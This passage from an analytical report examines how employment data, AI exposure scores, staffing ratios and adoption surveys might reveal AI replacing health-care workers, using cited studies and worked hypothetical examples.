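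Job growth has differed between parts of the sector. HealthLeaders reported that in November 2025 hospitals added 11,400 jobs, home health services 7,700 and physicians' offices 5,500. Home health employment grew by about 0.4% that month, twice as fast as the other two. The first estimates for January 2026 were gains of 50,000 jobs in ambulatory care (which includes physicians' offices and home health care), 18,000 in hospitals and 13,000 in nursing and residential care, according to *Healthcare Jobs Surged in January 2026* (2026).

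Faster growth in home care could mean that software is reducing office work but not hands-on work, or that more old people want care at home. Industry totals can't distinguish the two. They can also hide losses, as the NHS total did. A gain of 5,500 jobs at physicians' offices, for example, could combine 8,500 more medical assistants with 3,000 fewer receptionists. Individual layoffs are too small to show up in the totals. Revere Health's 177 job cuts equal about 1% of health care's gain in November, a weak month.

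### How exposure scores are built

Most researchers who have data on occupations identify those AI could affect by using exposure scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led by OpenAI, first published in 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For each work activity listed in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, human and AI raters judged whether access to a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time the activity takes without lowering quality.

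In the most widely used version, a task counts in full if the model alone would save that much time, and as half if the model would need extra software built around it:

exposure = share of tasks the model speeds up alone + 0.5 × share it speeds up with extra software

Suppose a medical receptionist has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot could speed up four of them, and four more would need a link to the booking system. The score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. A home carer with one task of each type, such as writing up a visit and planning a route, would score 0.15. (Both jobs are invented.)

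Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, use a more detailed method that splits 19,281 O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks. They had three AI models estimate what percentage of the time AI could save, what percentage of the work it could finish without a person, and what percentage still favours people because it needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment. The score is the average of three numbers: the first percentage, the second, and 100 minus the third. If AI could save 60% of a task's time and finish 30% of it alone, and 40% of it still favoured people, the score would be (60 + 30 + 60) / 3, or 50.

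When occupations were rated for four stages of AI, the average score rose from about 12 before generative AI to 27 with chatbots, 36 with models that reason through problems, and 45 with agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

Researchers then assign the score to every worker with the matching occupation code, usually regardless of industry, so a customer service representative at a hospital gets the same score as one at a phone company. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) notes that the score is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI.

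### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known use of these scores on payroll data is the Canaries Dashboard, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs with ADP's research arm and updates monthly. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes the dashboard's sample of 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The researchers rank the sample's more than 730 occupations by the Eloundou scores and divide them into five groups with equal numbers of occupations. The most exposed group had 38.3% of the workers, and the least exposed had 6.4%.

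For workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed fifth. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Compounded from November 2022 to April 2026, those rates amount to a loss of about 12% and a gain of about 7%. This age group made up only 7.4% of the sample, so the overall difference is small.

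Home health aides are the only care workers with their own chart on the dashboard. As of the October 2026 update, employment had grown more among aides aged 22 to 25 than among older aides, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Among software developers and customer service representatives, employment fell sharply for the youngest workers and grew for older ones.

The researchers say that the dashboard measures correlation and does not identify AI as the cause. In a February 2026 update to the study behind it, the falls in exposed occupations did not become statistically significant until 2024 under the broadest set of controls, and the earlier falls were probably due to other factors. The dashboard's charts do not include those controls.

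The sample is also a fixed set of firms with five years of continuous records. This prevents a new ADP client from being counted as a burst of hiring, but it leaves out firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider. If a hospital in the sample outsourced its medical coding to a company founded in 2024, the dashboard would show the jobs lost at the hospital but not those gained at the company. It would also miss new home care agencies, so it could understate growth in home care employment.

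Dominski and colleagues avoid these problems by using the Current Population Survey, which is nationally representative. They compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023 across occupations with similar workforces. For each 12-point rise in an occupation's exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% relative to other occupations. There was no clear change among workers aged 30 to 49 or 50 to 64. The same comparison for the years just before ChatGPT found a fall of 0.7%, which could easily be chance.

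The unemployment rate of young workers in these occupations did not rise, even though their numbers fell. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a school leaver who never gets hired as a medical secretary does not count as an unemployed medical secretary. The pattern therefore suggests that employers hired fewer beginners and kept their existing staff, which would also reduce the entry-level share of job adverts.

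The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Estimates for three-year periods ending in 2025 are between 3% and 5%, and the 8% estimate depends on the first two quarters of 2026. The estimate jumped from 3% to 8% from one quarter to the next, which is fast for a change in the workforce. The survey also collected no data in October 2025 because of the federal government shutdown. Controlling for the share of an occupation's work done remotely reduces the 8% estimate by a third to a half.

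The payroll and household data have different weaknesses, so their agreement on the age split is good evidence that the split is real. Their agreement is weaker evidence that AI caused the split, because any other change that affected young office workers would appear in both datasets. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI.

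### Health care as the comparison group

Neither source provides much direct evidence about AI in health care. Dominski and colleagues divided their estimate for young workers among occupation groups. Office and administrative support accounted for 42% of it, with customer service representatives alone contributing about a quarter. Healthcare practitioners, including nurses and doctors, contributed another 12%, even though AI exposure rose little in their jobs and their young workforce held up.

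The estimate measures a gap in employment growth between occupations. If the number of young office clerks fell by 4% while the number of young nurses rose by 4%, the gap would be eight percentage points, but only half of it would come from the fall in clerks. Occupations with below-average increases in exposure account for about two fifths of the estimated 8%.

Growth in health care jobs, whatever its cause, thus makes AI's apparent effect on office jobs larger. If Medicaid cuts slow the hiring of young nurses and aides in 2027, the gap between the two groups will narrow, and AI will seem to harm office workers less even if nothing has changed for them.

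The dashboard's figures for young women also show that much besides AI affects employment in low-exposure jobs. Over the past year, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.6% in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, while employment of men the same age grew by 1.1%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Young home health aides were gaining jobs, and their occupation belongs partly to that fifth, so the losses must have been in other occupations. Researchers studying care would learn more from a comparison within the sector, such as between young medical secretaries and young nursing assistants at the same hospitals. ADP's records seem detailed enough for such a comparison, but the dashboard does not publish one.

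### Different raters, different scores

Exposure scores depend heavily on which AI model does the rating. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, gave nine AI models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. They calculated scores for British workers, weighting each task by how important the workers said it was. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another.

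The models agreed much more closely on how to rank jobs by exposure, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between their rankings. Saying that medical secretaries are more exposed than physiotherapists is therefore safer than saying that a given percentage of NHS jobs is highly exposed. But even rankings can be too unstable for some purposes. When Henseke and colleagues applied the nine sets of scores to British job adverts, all nine showed adverts for exposed occupations falling relative to others after 2022. After they adjusted for how suitable each occupation was for remote work, seven sets showed a relative rise and two showed a small fall.

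Exposure ratings from different AI models vary most for jobs that matter for care. Lund and colleagues cite a study that gave three newer models the original Eloundou instructions and found a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure. The ratings varied most for supervisors and for occupations that combine mental and physical tasks, groups that include care home managers and ward nurses. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared eight models and found that ratings varied most for administrative and clerical tasks.

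This second result is surprising, because clerical work is mostly text and should be easy to rate. The difficulty is possibly that the answer depends on what the software can connect to. A model can draft a referral letter by itself, but it can book the appointment only if it has access to the hospital's system, and raters may make different assumptions about its access.

Some researchers replace ratings with logs of what people ask AI systems to do. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows that this creates a different problem, because a platform's users are not typical workers. People in computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 32% of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude but 3.4% of US employment. Switching only the source of the logs changed the estimated effect of AI on employment by a factor of up to 1.9, and logs from the consumer and business versions of Claude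 gave effects in opposite directions. Adjusting the logs to match the workforce shrank the estimates by 42% to 93%.

Care work would be especially hard to see in these logs. A home carer may never open a chatbot at work, and a doctor's AI scribe usually runs in separate software. The logs also miss workers replaced by AI, because they no longer use it for their old jobs. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data capture augmentation better than substitution. That is a reason for caution about the dashboard's finding that young workers fared worse in occupations where Claude users delegated whole tasks instead of collaborating on them.

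### Why hands-on care scores low

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored 17,951 pairs of occupations and tasks using a different method from Eloundou and colleagues, starting with a "physical gate" that screens out tasks requiring physical work. Its scores correlated with the Eloundou scores at about 0.91 across all tasks, but at only about 0.4 among tasks that passed the gate. The two methods agree mainly on which tasks are physical, and much less on which of the remaining tasks AI can do.

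A care worker's low AI exposure score largely reflects the physical nature of the job. The Eloundou method rates only what a language model and related software could do, so washing a resident scores zero regardless of progress in robotics. The method of Dominski and colleagues counts physical presence and personal trust as human advantages. Both methods are reasonable for the technology available at the time of the ratings, but neither forecasts what machines will be able to do in a care home in ten years.

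Sensors could affect care jobs sooner than robots do, because part of the work is being present in case something goes wrong. In a hypothetical care home, night staff check 30 residents five times a night, at three minutes a check, which takes 7.5 hours in total. If bed sensors made half of the checks unnecessary, the home would need 3.75 fewer staff hours each night, even with no machines providing physical care. An AI exposure score based on reading and writing tasks would not change.

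Employers expect to use more machines. In a survey of firms in four countries, reported by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, robotics and autonomous vehicles had relatively large gaps between current use and the use firms expected in three years. The survey was not specific to care, and firms' expectations are often wrong, but an indicator for care work should at least include purchases of sensors and lifting equipment. Growth in young home health aides' employment shows that employers want more of them now, but it is weak evidence of whether machines could do some of their work.

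### Medical transcription

Medical transcription, the work of turning doctors' recorded dictation into written reports, is probably the longest-running case of automation in health care. It shows how slowly and ambiguously substitution can appear in official statistics. The occupation had roughly 100,000 jobs in the late 2000s. By 2025 it had about 42,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*.

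Automation was one of three changes that contributed to the fall. Speech recognition software began to produce a first draft from the recording, so transcriptionists spent more time correcting text and less time typing. At first this reshaped the job, but correcting a draft is usually faster than typing a report, so each worker could handle more reports and employers needed fewer workers. The Bureau now lists speech recognition as the most common technology in the job and typing from audio playback as less common.

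Offshoring also reduced the number of transcriptionists employed in the United States. Recordings are easy to send abroad, and companies moved some of the typing to India and other countries with lower wages. People still did the work, so human hours per report need not have fallen. Electronic health records let doctors type their own notes or click through templates, which shifted the transcriptionist's task to someone paid far more. Some of the documentation time that AI scribes now save doctors is probably work that transcriptionists used to do.

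Employment figures alone can't show how much of the fall each change caused. A researcher would also need the number of reports, the hours people spent on each and the country where they worked. These are the terms of the identity relating human hours to the volume of care.

The Bureau projects a further fall of only 4% by 2035, to 40,200 jobs, but the decline may be faster. O*NET OnLine's *Medical Transcriptionists* gives 43,900 jobs for 2024, from the previous set of projections. The 2025 figure is 1,900 lower, and the Bureau now expects a loss of about that size over the next ten years. Part of the one-year drop may come from rounding or from changes in how the Bureau makes its estimates, so it does not prove a faster decline.

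Employment of transcriptionists could fall faster than projected without any layoffs. The Bureau expects about 6,200 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers filled only three quarters of them, the occupation would lose about 1,550 more jobs a year than projected and would reach the loss projected for 2035 in a little over a year. The number of openings employers leave unfilled is therefore a much earlier indicator than the number of layoffs.

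Pay could be an even earlier indicator. Some employers pay transcriptionists by the volume of text they produce, so a fall in dictation would reduce these workers' earnings before it reduced their number. Workers at outside contractors may be affected first. About 30% of transcriptionists, or 12,600 people, work in administrative and support services, which include transcription companies and temporary staffing agencies. Their median pay was $33,280 in 2025, compared with $46,750 in hospitals. If they lost their jobs, health care's employment total would not change, because the employer survey counts them in a different industry.

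### A job without its own series

Human scribes are the workers most directly at risk from AI scribes, but the official statistics have no separate figure for them. O*NET OnLine lists "Medical Scribe" and "Scribe" as job titles under medical transcriptionists, although transcriptionists work from a recording after the consultation and scribes work during it. None of the 15 tasks that O\*NET lists for the occupation mentions sitting in on a consultation, so an exposure score based on those tasks describes the transcriptionist's job but also applies to scribes.

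Counting transcriptionists and scribes together hides changes in both. As a made-up example, suppose that 27,000 of the 42,000 workers are transcriptionists and 15,000 are scribes. If a fifth of the scribes lost their jobs to AI in one year, the total would fall by 7%, and most readers would assume the old decline in transcription was continuing. When hospitals were hiring more scribes, that growth could have hidden a steeper fall in transcription.

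Actual cases of substitution are small compared with total scribe employment. At Wisconsin, 215 fewer clinicians used remote human scribes after the health system expanded its AI scribe. Even if each clinician had a full-time scribe, the loss would be about 0.5% of the national count of scribes. That count may also miss some scribes, because an employer could classify a scribe who also prepares examination rooms as a medical assistant.

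Dominski and colleagues rank transcriptionists sixth among all occupations for the increase in exposure since generative AI arrived, just behind technical writers. But the household survey is far too small to track the occupation reliably from quarter to quarter, and the Bureau publishes detailed occupational estimates only once a year. Payroll companies are better placed to provide frequent counts, if their records include job titles as well as occupation codes. A monthly count of people with "scribe" in their title, broken down by age and by whether they work for a hospital or a contractor, would give the earliest national figure for this job. It would still miss remote scribes who work abroad for foreign companies, because they are not on American payrolls.

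## Staffing ratios and hours of care per patient

Payroll data show how many people an employer pays, but not how much care each patient gets. A hospital that opened two new wards could cut staff on all its old ones and still report more jobs. Staffing ratios avoid this problem by dividing staff by patients. Hospitals call the most precise version hours per patient day, and nursing homes call it hours per resident day:

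hours per patient day = hours worked by care staff ÷ patient days

A patient day is one patient in a bed for one day. A hypothetical ward with 24 patients on each day of a 30-day month has 720 patient days. If its nurses and assistants work 4,320 hours that month, they work 6.0 hours per patient day.

Those six hours include time away from the bedside. According to NHS England's *Care hours per patient day (CHPPD) data*, the English version of the measure also counts time spent preparing medicines, updating records and talking to other departments. A ward can therefore give patients more attention without its ratio changing. Suppose staff on the invented ward divide their time as the nurses in the Italian study did, with 45% on direct care and 9% on records. If software halved the time spent on records and staff spent the time saved on direct care, each patient would get 16 more minutes of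 direct care a day, an increase of 10%, and the ratio would still be 6.0.

### The same ratio with different staff

The ratio also stays the same if a hospital replaces registered nurses with cheaper staff. Suppose the ward in this example installs sensors that track patients' pulse and breathing, and a remote nurse watches the readings from four wards around the clock. The hospital then replaces a quarter of the ward's registered nurse hours with assistant hours.

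| Hours per day, 24 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses on the ward | 96 | 72 |
| Assistants on the ward | 48 | 72 |
| Remote nurse (a quarter of 24 hours) | 0 | 6 |
| Hours per patient day, ward staff only | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Registered nurse hours per patient day, ward staff only | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The overall ratio doesn't show the change in staffing. Counting registered nurses separately shows it but exaggerates it, because their ward hours fell by 25% while their total hours, including the remote nurse's, fell by 19%. Total human hours rose from 144 to 150 a day. A hospital that couldn't recruit enough nurses might make the same change without any sensors, so even a clear shift in skill mix is weak evidence of AI substitution unless it follows the introduction of an AI tool.

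Changes in the number of patients can also make the ratio misleading. English hospitals count the patients on each ward at 23:59. If better discharge software let two of the 24 patients go home in the evening instead of the next morning, the ratio would rise from 6.0 to 6.5 with the same staff. NHS England's *Care hours per patient day (CHPPD)* acknowledges that the midnight count misses the day's peaks and turnover, but defends it as a consistent basis for comparing wards.

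### Three sets of records

American nursing homes file the most detailed staffing records. Through the Payroll-Based Journal, they report the hours they paid each worker to work each day to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. Under CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll-Based Journal Long-Term Care Facility Policy Manual* (2025), they have 45 days from the end of each quarter to file. The file described in CMS's *Payroll Based Journal Daily Nurse Staffing* (2025) came out on 9 December 2025 and ran only to 30 June, so a cut in staffing at the start of April 2025 would have taken about eight months to become public.

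English data are less detailed but come out sooner. Hospital trusts report each ward's hours by the 11th working day of the next month, and NHS England publishes the figures a month later. For example, it published the February 2023 data in April 2023.

American hospitals have no national equivalent of the Payroll-Based Journal. The nearest thing is the cost report that each hospital sends Medicare once a year, up to five months after its financial year ends. If that year is the calendar year, a staffing cut made in January 2026 would first appear in a report due in May 2027.

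| Record | Level of detail | Delay | Agency staff | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll-Based Journal | Each worker, each day | Five to eight months | Included and labelled | Excluded |
| Care hours per patient day (England) | Each ward, each month | One to three months | Included but not labelled | Excluded if they cover several wards |
| Medicare cost reports | Whole hospital, each year | Five to 17 months before filing | Reported as contract labour | Included in totals if the hospital pays them |

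None of these records includes the work that software does, so a researcher has to find out separately when a ward or home started using a tool.

The Payroll-Based Journal classifies workers by their main role. If a nurse spends an hour less on charts and an hour more with residents, the entry doesn't change. The Journal also omits unpaid time. A salaried nurse who works ten hours but is paid for eight is recorded as working eight, so software that removed two hours of unpaid charting wouldn't change the record. Reporting is optional for most office staff, the group whose work AI is most likely to affect first.

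One category in the Journal, registered nurses with administrative duties, comes close to office work. It includes the nurses who complete the standard resident assessments that homes must send to CMS. Software that drafted these assessments would probably reduce these nurses' hours before anyone else's. But CMS accepts only hours worked on site. LeadingAge New York's *Off-Site Staffing in Nursing Homes* (2025), a notice from an association of care providers, explains that off-site nurses may enter and send the assessment data, but homes can't report their hours. A home that let an assessment nurse work from another building would therefore show the same fall in reported hours as one that had replaced the nurse with software.

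Some of the reported hours are also wrong. The US health department's inspector general checked the registered nurse hours that homes reported for March 2024. Its report, *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (HHS OIG, 2026), estimates that about 938,000 hours, or 5% of the total, lacked proper support, and that the problem affected 42% of the nurses. Errors that stay the same each quarter don't distort a trend, but a home that corrected its reporting after an audit would appear to have cut nurse hours.

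Both the Journal and the English data include agency staff, whom the social care vacancy rate seems to leave out. Ending agency shifts is easier than dismissing employees, so contract hours per resident day are probably the first figure in the Journal to fall when a home needs less labour. They also fall when recruitment gets easier. Total hours distinguish the two cases, because a home that has only taken on its agency workers as employees will have the same total as before.

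### Remote observers and scheduling software

Some hospital patients, such as those who are confused and likely to fall, need constant watching. English trusts count this supervision in care hours per patient day. Suppose two patients on the invented ward each have an assistant beside them day and night. This adds 48 hours of care a day and raises the ward's ratio from 6.0 to 8.0. The hospital then installs cameras, and one observer in another building watches 12 patients from several wards. The ward's ratio falls by 25%, back to 6.0. Total staff hours, including the observers' time, fall by 23%, because the two patients account for only four of the observers' 24 hours a day.

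The ratio reflects that change well, but the cameras don't use AI. If the hospital later added software that raised an alert when a patient tried to get up, one observer might watch 24 patients instead of 12. The observers' hours would halve, but no ward's ratio would change, because none of them included the observers. Ward ratios also leave out technicians who watch heart monitors for several wards at once and remote nurses who do admission interviews across a hospital. The substitution most directly due to AI may therefore happen among staff the ratios don't count. Researchers would need the number of patients per remote observer, which a hospital could calculate from its rosters.

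Scheduling software creates a different problem, because it can lower staff hours per patient without taking over any part of a nurse's job. Suppose the number of patients on a ward varies evenly between 20 and 28, and the ward schedules 168 staff hours every day to have enough on the busiest days. It averages 7.0 hours per patient. If software predicted the number of patients well enough to schedule six hours for each, the average would fall to 6.0 and the ward would need 14% fewer hours. Patients on the busiest days would get as much care as before, while those on quieter days would get less.

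Daily data would help to identify the cause, since staff hours would start to rise and fall with the number of patients. The Payroll-Based Journal is suited to this because CMS publishes the number of residents for each day alongside the hours. English trusts report only monthly totals, but these cover both planned and actual hours. If a ward's planned hours fall, its managers have decided that it needs fewer staff. If only the actual hours fall, the ward is probably failing to fill its shifts.

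### Where the law sets a minimum

Legal minimums limit how far a ratio can fall. Suppose the law requires 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident day, so a home with 100 residents must provide 348 hours a day. The home provides 360 and buys software that would let it manage with 330. It can cut only 12 of the 30 hours it no longer needs, so hours fall by 3.3% instead of 8.3%. A home already at 348 could cut none. Substitution may then show up as a change in which staff provide the 348 hours, or as pressure on the government to change what counts toward the minimum.

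A US rule adopted in May 2024 but never enforced would have required nursing homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident day. Registered nurses would have had to provide at least 0.55 of those hours and nurse aides at least 2.45, while any nursing staff could have provided the other 0.48. The rule would also have required a registered nurse on site at all times. Two federal courts struck down these standards, and in July 2025 Congress barred the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) from enforcing them until 30 September 2034. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) removed them from the regulations effective 2 February 2026.

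In late 2026, American nursing homes have no federal minimum for hours of nursing care per resident. They must have a registered nurse on duty for eight consecutive hours a day and, unless they have a waiver, a full-time director of nursing. Many states set their own minimums, which vary widely.

The repeal of the 2024 staffing rule should make substitution easier to see, because fewer homes will be held at a legal minimum. But homes that hired staff to prepare for the rule may have let them go after July 2025, which could be mistaken for a fall in the need for labour. A fall in hours at homes that were always well above 3.48 hours per resident per day would be better evidence of substitution, because those homes had no reason to hire for the rule.

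US nursing homes cannot include remote nurses in the hours they report, because CMS requires nurses to work on site and be available for direct care. In England, a nurse who monitors one ward remotely and is on its roster might count towards care hours per patient day, but one who covers four wards does not. Sensors do not count towards the hours in either system.

Japan generally requires nursing homes to have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*). In April 2024 the health ministry lowered the requirement from 1 to 0.9 per three residents for certain private care homes that use monitoring sensors and other tools, provided they can show that neither care nor staff workloads have worsened. A home with 90 residents would then need 27 staff instead of 30.

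That decision is an unusually clear signal because it has a date and a size. A government accepted that technology could replace up to a tenth of the legal minimum staffing, provided that homes first produced evidence. But the decision only permits lower staffing. The homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied belong to a different category, and averaged 1.2 residents per care worker or nurse in long-term care and 1.5 in rehabilitation. Those figures count people, many of them part-time, so the margin in hours is smaller, but the average home was not close to the limit. Homes with that much slack could already cut staff without a concession. A better indicator would be the number of homes that adopt the lower ratio and their hours before and after.

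### Order-entry software in American nursing homes

AI tools are too new for long studies of their effect on staffing ratios, but some older automation has been in use long enough. *Does Technology Substitute for Nurses?* (Lu, Rui and Seidmann, 2017) examined computerized order entry, which lets a doctor type a prescription into a system that sends it to the pharmacy and updates the resident's record. Under the paper system, nurses copied out the prescription, rang the doctor to check it and ordered the medicine.

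Order-entry software seems to save nurses time. Lu and colleagues cite a study of intensive care units, based on about 32 hours of observation, in which nurses spent 427 minutes on reading and documentation with paper orders and 322 minutes with the software. But their own study of 2,119 American nursing homes from 2006 to 2012 found that adopting the software had no significant effect on average hours per resident day for licensed nurses (registered nurses and the less qualified licensed practical nurses).

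The average combined opposite changes in two groups of homes. Lu and colleagues called a home "high-end" if its staffing in 2005 was further above the state minimum than the median home's, and "low-end" otherwise. After adopting the software, high-end homes cut licensed nursing by 0.110 hours per resident day, and low-end homes increased it by 0.145. In a home with 100 residents, that is 11 fewer hours a day for a high-end home or 14.5 more for a low-end one.

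| Staff | High-end homes | Low-end homes |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed nurses, hours per resident day | −5.8% | +7.6% |
| Nurse aides | −2.3% | +3.9% |

Both percentages for licensed nurses appear to be based on the average for all homes, about 1.9 hours. High-end homes started with more hours than that, so the cut was smaller than 5.8% as a share of their own hours, and the increase in low-end homes was larger than 7.6%.

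Lu and colleagues explain the split with a simple model, in which a home chooses its staffing to maximize:

surplus = revenue from quality − wage × staff, where quality = staffing ratio × automation

Better software gives a nursing home a reason to hire, because each nurse hour adds more to quality. It also gives the home a reason to cut staff, because it raises quality at any staffing level and each further improvement brings in less extra revenue than the last. The first effect is larger for a home with a poor reputation, so it hires. Better care can help it attract Medicare residents, who bring in around $500 a day, instead of Medicaid residents, who bring in under $194. A home that already attracts the best-paying residents gains little from further improvement, so it cuts staff to save on wages.

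Homes that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect staffing, such as having more ambitious managers. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect staffing in any other way. They chose the share of hospitals in the same county that had order entry, because hospitals and nursing homes draw on the same local IT suppliers. Hospital adoption had no detectable effect on nurses' wages or the supply of nurses, which supports the choice.

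The evidence for a staffing increase in low-end homes is more convincing than the evidence for a cut in high-end ones. Homes with unusually low or high staffing in 2005 would probably have moved back towards the average anyway. The main model uses the same year effects for both groups, so its estimates of the software's effect could include some of this drift. Lu and colleagues also analysed each group separately, year by year, and found that staffing rose substantially after adoption in low-end homes but showed only a weak downward trend in high-end homes.

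Even so, the study gives good reason not to judge AI by its average effect on hours. If a scheduling or charting tool had the same effects today, some homes would cut nurses and others would hire them, so the national ratio would barely change. Grouping homes by their staffing levels before adoption would separate the two, as long as the comparison allowed for regression to the mean.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

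Unlike order entry, robots affect physical work. Japan's health ministry counts a range of machines as robots, including lifting aids, but the most common type is a monitoring system that detects when a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help. Eggleston and colleagues analysed a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot.

Japanese nursing homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than similar homes without them. This comparison may understate the robots' effect on staffing if homes that struggle to recruit are more likely to buy them. The researchers therefore used subsidies as an instrumental variable, because prefectures planned to subsidize different numbers of robots per nursing home, apparently for reasons unrelated to local labour shortages. They estimated that adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%.

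These estimates are implausibly large. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more. The subsidy typically covered half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000. A few bed sensors seem unlikely to lead a home to hire a dozen people, especially when homes were almost full and their revenue did not clearly grow. Prefectures that planned more robots may also have supported their care homes in other ways, although the estimates control for subsidies to recruit staff.

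A later study by three of the same researchers points to a much smaller effect. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 and found that employment rose with robot adoption and that workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. In a Cato Institute brief on the study, they report that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 people. This result is a correlation, and growing homes may buy more of everything. But it is close to the plain comparison from 2017 and more believable than 28%.

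Neither result shows that hours per resident day went up. All of the growth in 2017 was among non-regular staff, who often work part-time, and the survey did not record hours. For example, a home with 30 regular care workers on 40 hours a week and 12 non-regular ones on 20 hours has 1,440 staff hours a week. If it doubles its non-regular staff to 24 and loses six regular workers, it has 48 workers instead of 42 but the same total hours. Eggleston and colleagues' estimates for regular staff were negative, though not statistically significant. ITIF, an American think tank, reports a 3% fall in full-time care workers in the later study. Eggleston and colleagues accept that the effect on total hours may be neutral.

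The robots' clearest benefit may be in keeping staff. About a third of the homes in 2017 said that retention was a problem, and adopting robots made homes less likely to report this. The estimated effect on actual turnover was also a reduction, but it was not statistically significant. In the later study, staff quit less often as homes adopted more robots, and residents had fewer bed sores and were physically restrained less. Homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls.

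Lower turnover can also reduce a care home's vacancies when the home still needs as many staff as before, but its hours of care per resident day would show that nobody had been displaced.

The robots have so far saved only some of the time they could. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Stanford (2026) describes the 2017 findings, which appeared in *Health Affairs Review* in August 2026, as evidence that robots can ease staff shortages without necessarily displacing workers. That is a fair summary for the robots of 2017, most of which did one job each, but a system that monitored every bed and also wrote the night report could have a different effect.

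### How soon the hours change

Hours per patient day is the staffing measure closest to what patients experience. If a ward's figure drops from 6.0 to 5.5, each patient gets on average half an hour less staff time a day. NHS England warns that the measure doesn't show whether care is safe or effective, but a drop of that size would be a good reason to look at falls, bed sores and medication errors.

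Hours of care per patient are a slow indicator of AI substitution. Suppose a ward has 40 staff, four of whom leave each year, and after buying new software it replaces only two of them. Its job adverts would halve almost at once, but its care hours would take a year to fall by 5%. The first unfilled post would show up in the English data within about three months, but hardly anyone would notice it, because it would lower hours per patient by only 2.5%, the same as an average of 0.6 more patients at midnight.

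The delay matters less when the ratio is used to check an earlier warning sign. If a hospital group advertised far fewer nursing assistant posts in the spring, and its assistant hours per patient day were the same the following winter, it probably had fewer patients or fewer leavers. If assistant hours per patient day had instead fallen only on wards with remote observation, while registered nurse hours held steady, the next step would be to find out how many people worked in the observation room.

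## Surveys, layoff notices and reported job losses

Audit logs, payrolls and staffing records show that work has changed but don't record why. Surveys, layoff notices and news reports are the early sources most likely to mention AI directly, because they include accounts from employers, workers or unions. However, those giving the accounts may not know the reason for the change, or may gain something by giving a particular one.

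### Care employers in the Census survey

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks employers whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. It samples about 1.2 million businesses and contacts each one every 12 weeks for a year, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). In the round ending 3 May 2026, 19.8% of businesses had used AI (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The rate was 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

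*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector* (Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues, 2025) puts the AI adoption rate in health care at 8.3% in early 2025, compared with 11.6% in finance and 19.2% in professional services. Between 2023 and 2025, the rate rose from 4.6% to 8.7% among clinics and other outpatient providers, but only from 3.1% to 4.5% in nursing and residential care.

The 8.3% is now too low, partly because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", which a clinic could take to exclude its billing software. It now asks about AI in any business function. The national rate was 10% in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank.

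*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares the two wordings in five large industries, apparently including health care. Reported adoption was higher under the new wording, by between 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. Applying these increases to health care's 8.3% gives a range of about 12% to 21%, before any real growth since spring 2025. Joining the old series to the new one would therefore show a boom in late 2025 that came mostly from the change of wording.

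Estimates for a single sector are also noisy, with standard errors of 1 to 3 percentage points according to Goldschlag. With a standard error of 2 points, two health care estimates would have to differ by about 5.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pooling many survey rounds, as Nguyen and colleagues did, reduces the noise but means changes take longer to detect.

The question about expected AI use over the next six months is a more useful early indicator. Goldschlag found that businesses' expectations matched their later use well and began rising in August 2024, about six months before use sped up. However, these expectations predict adoption, and any change in jobs would come several steps later.

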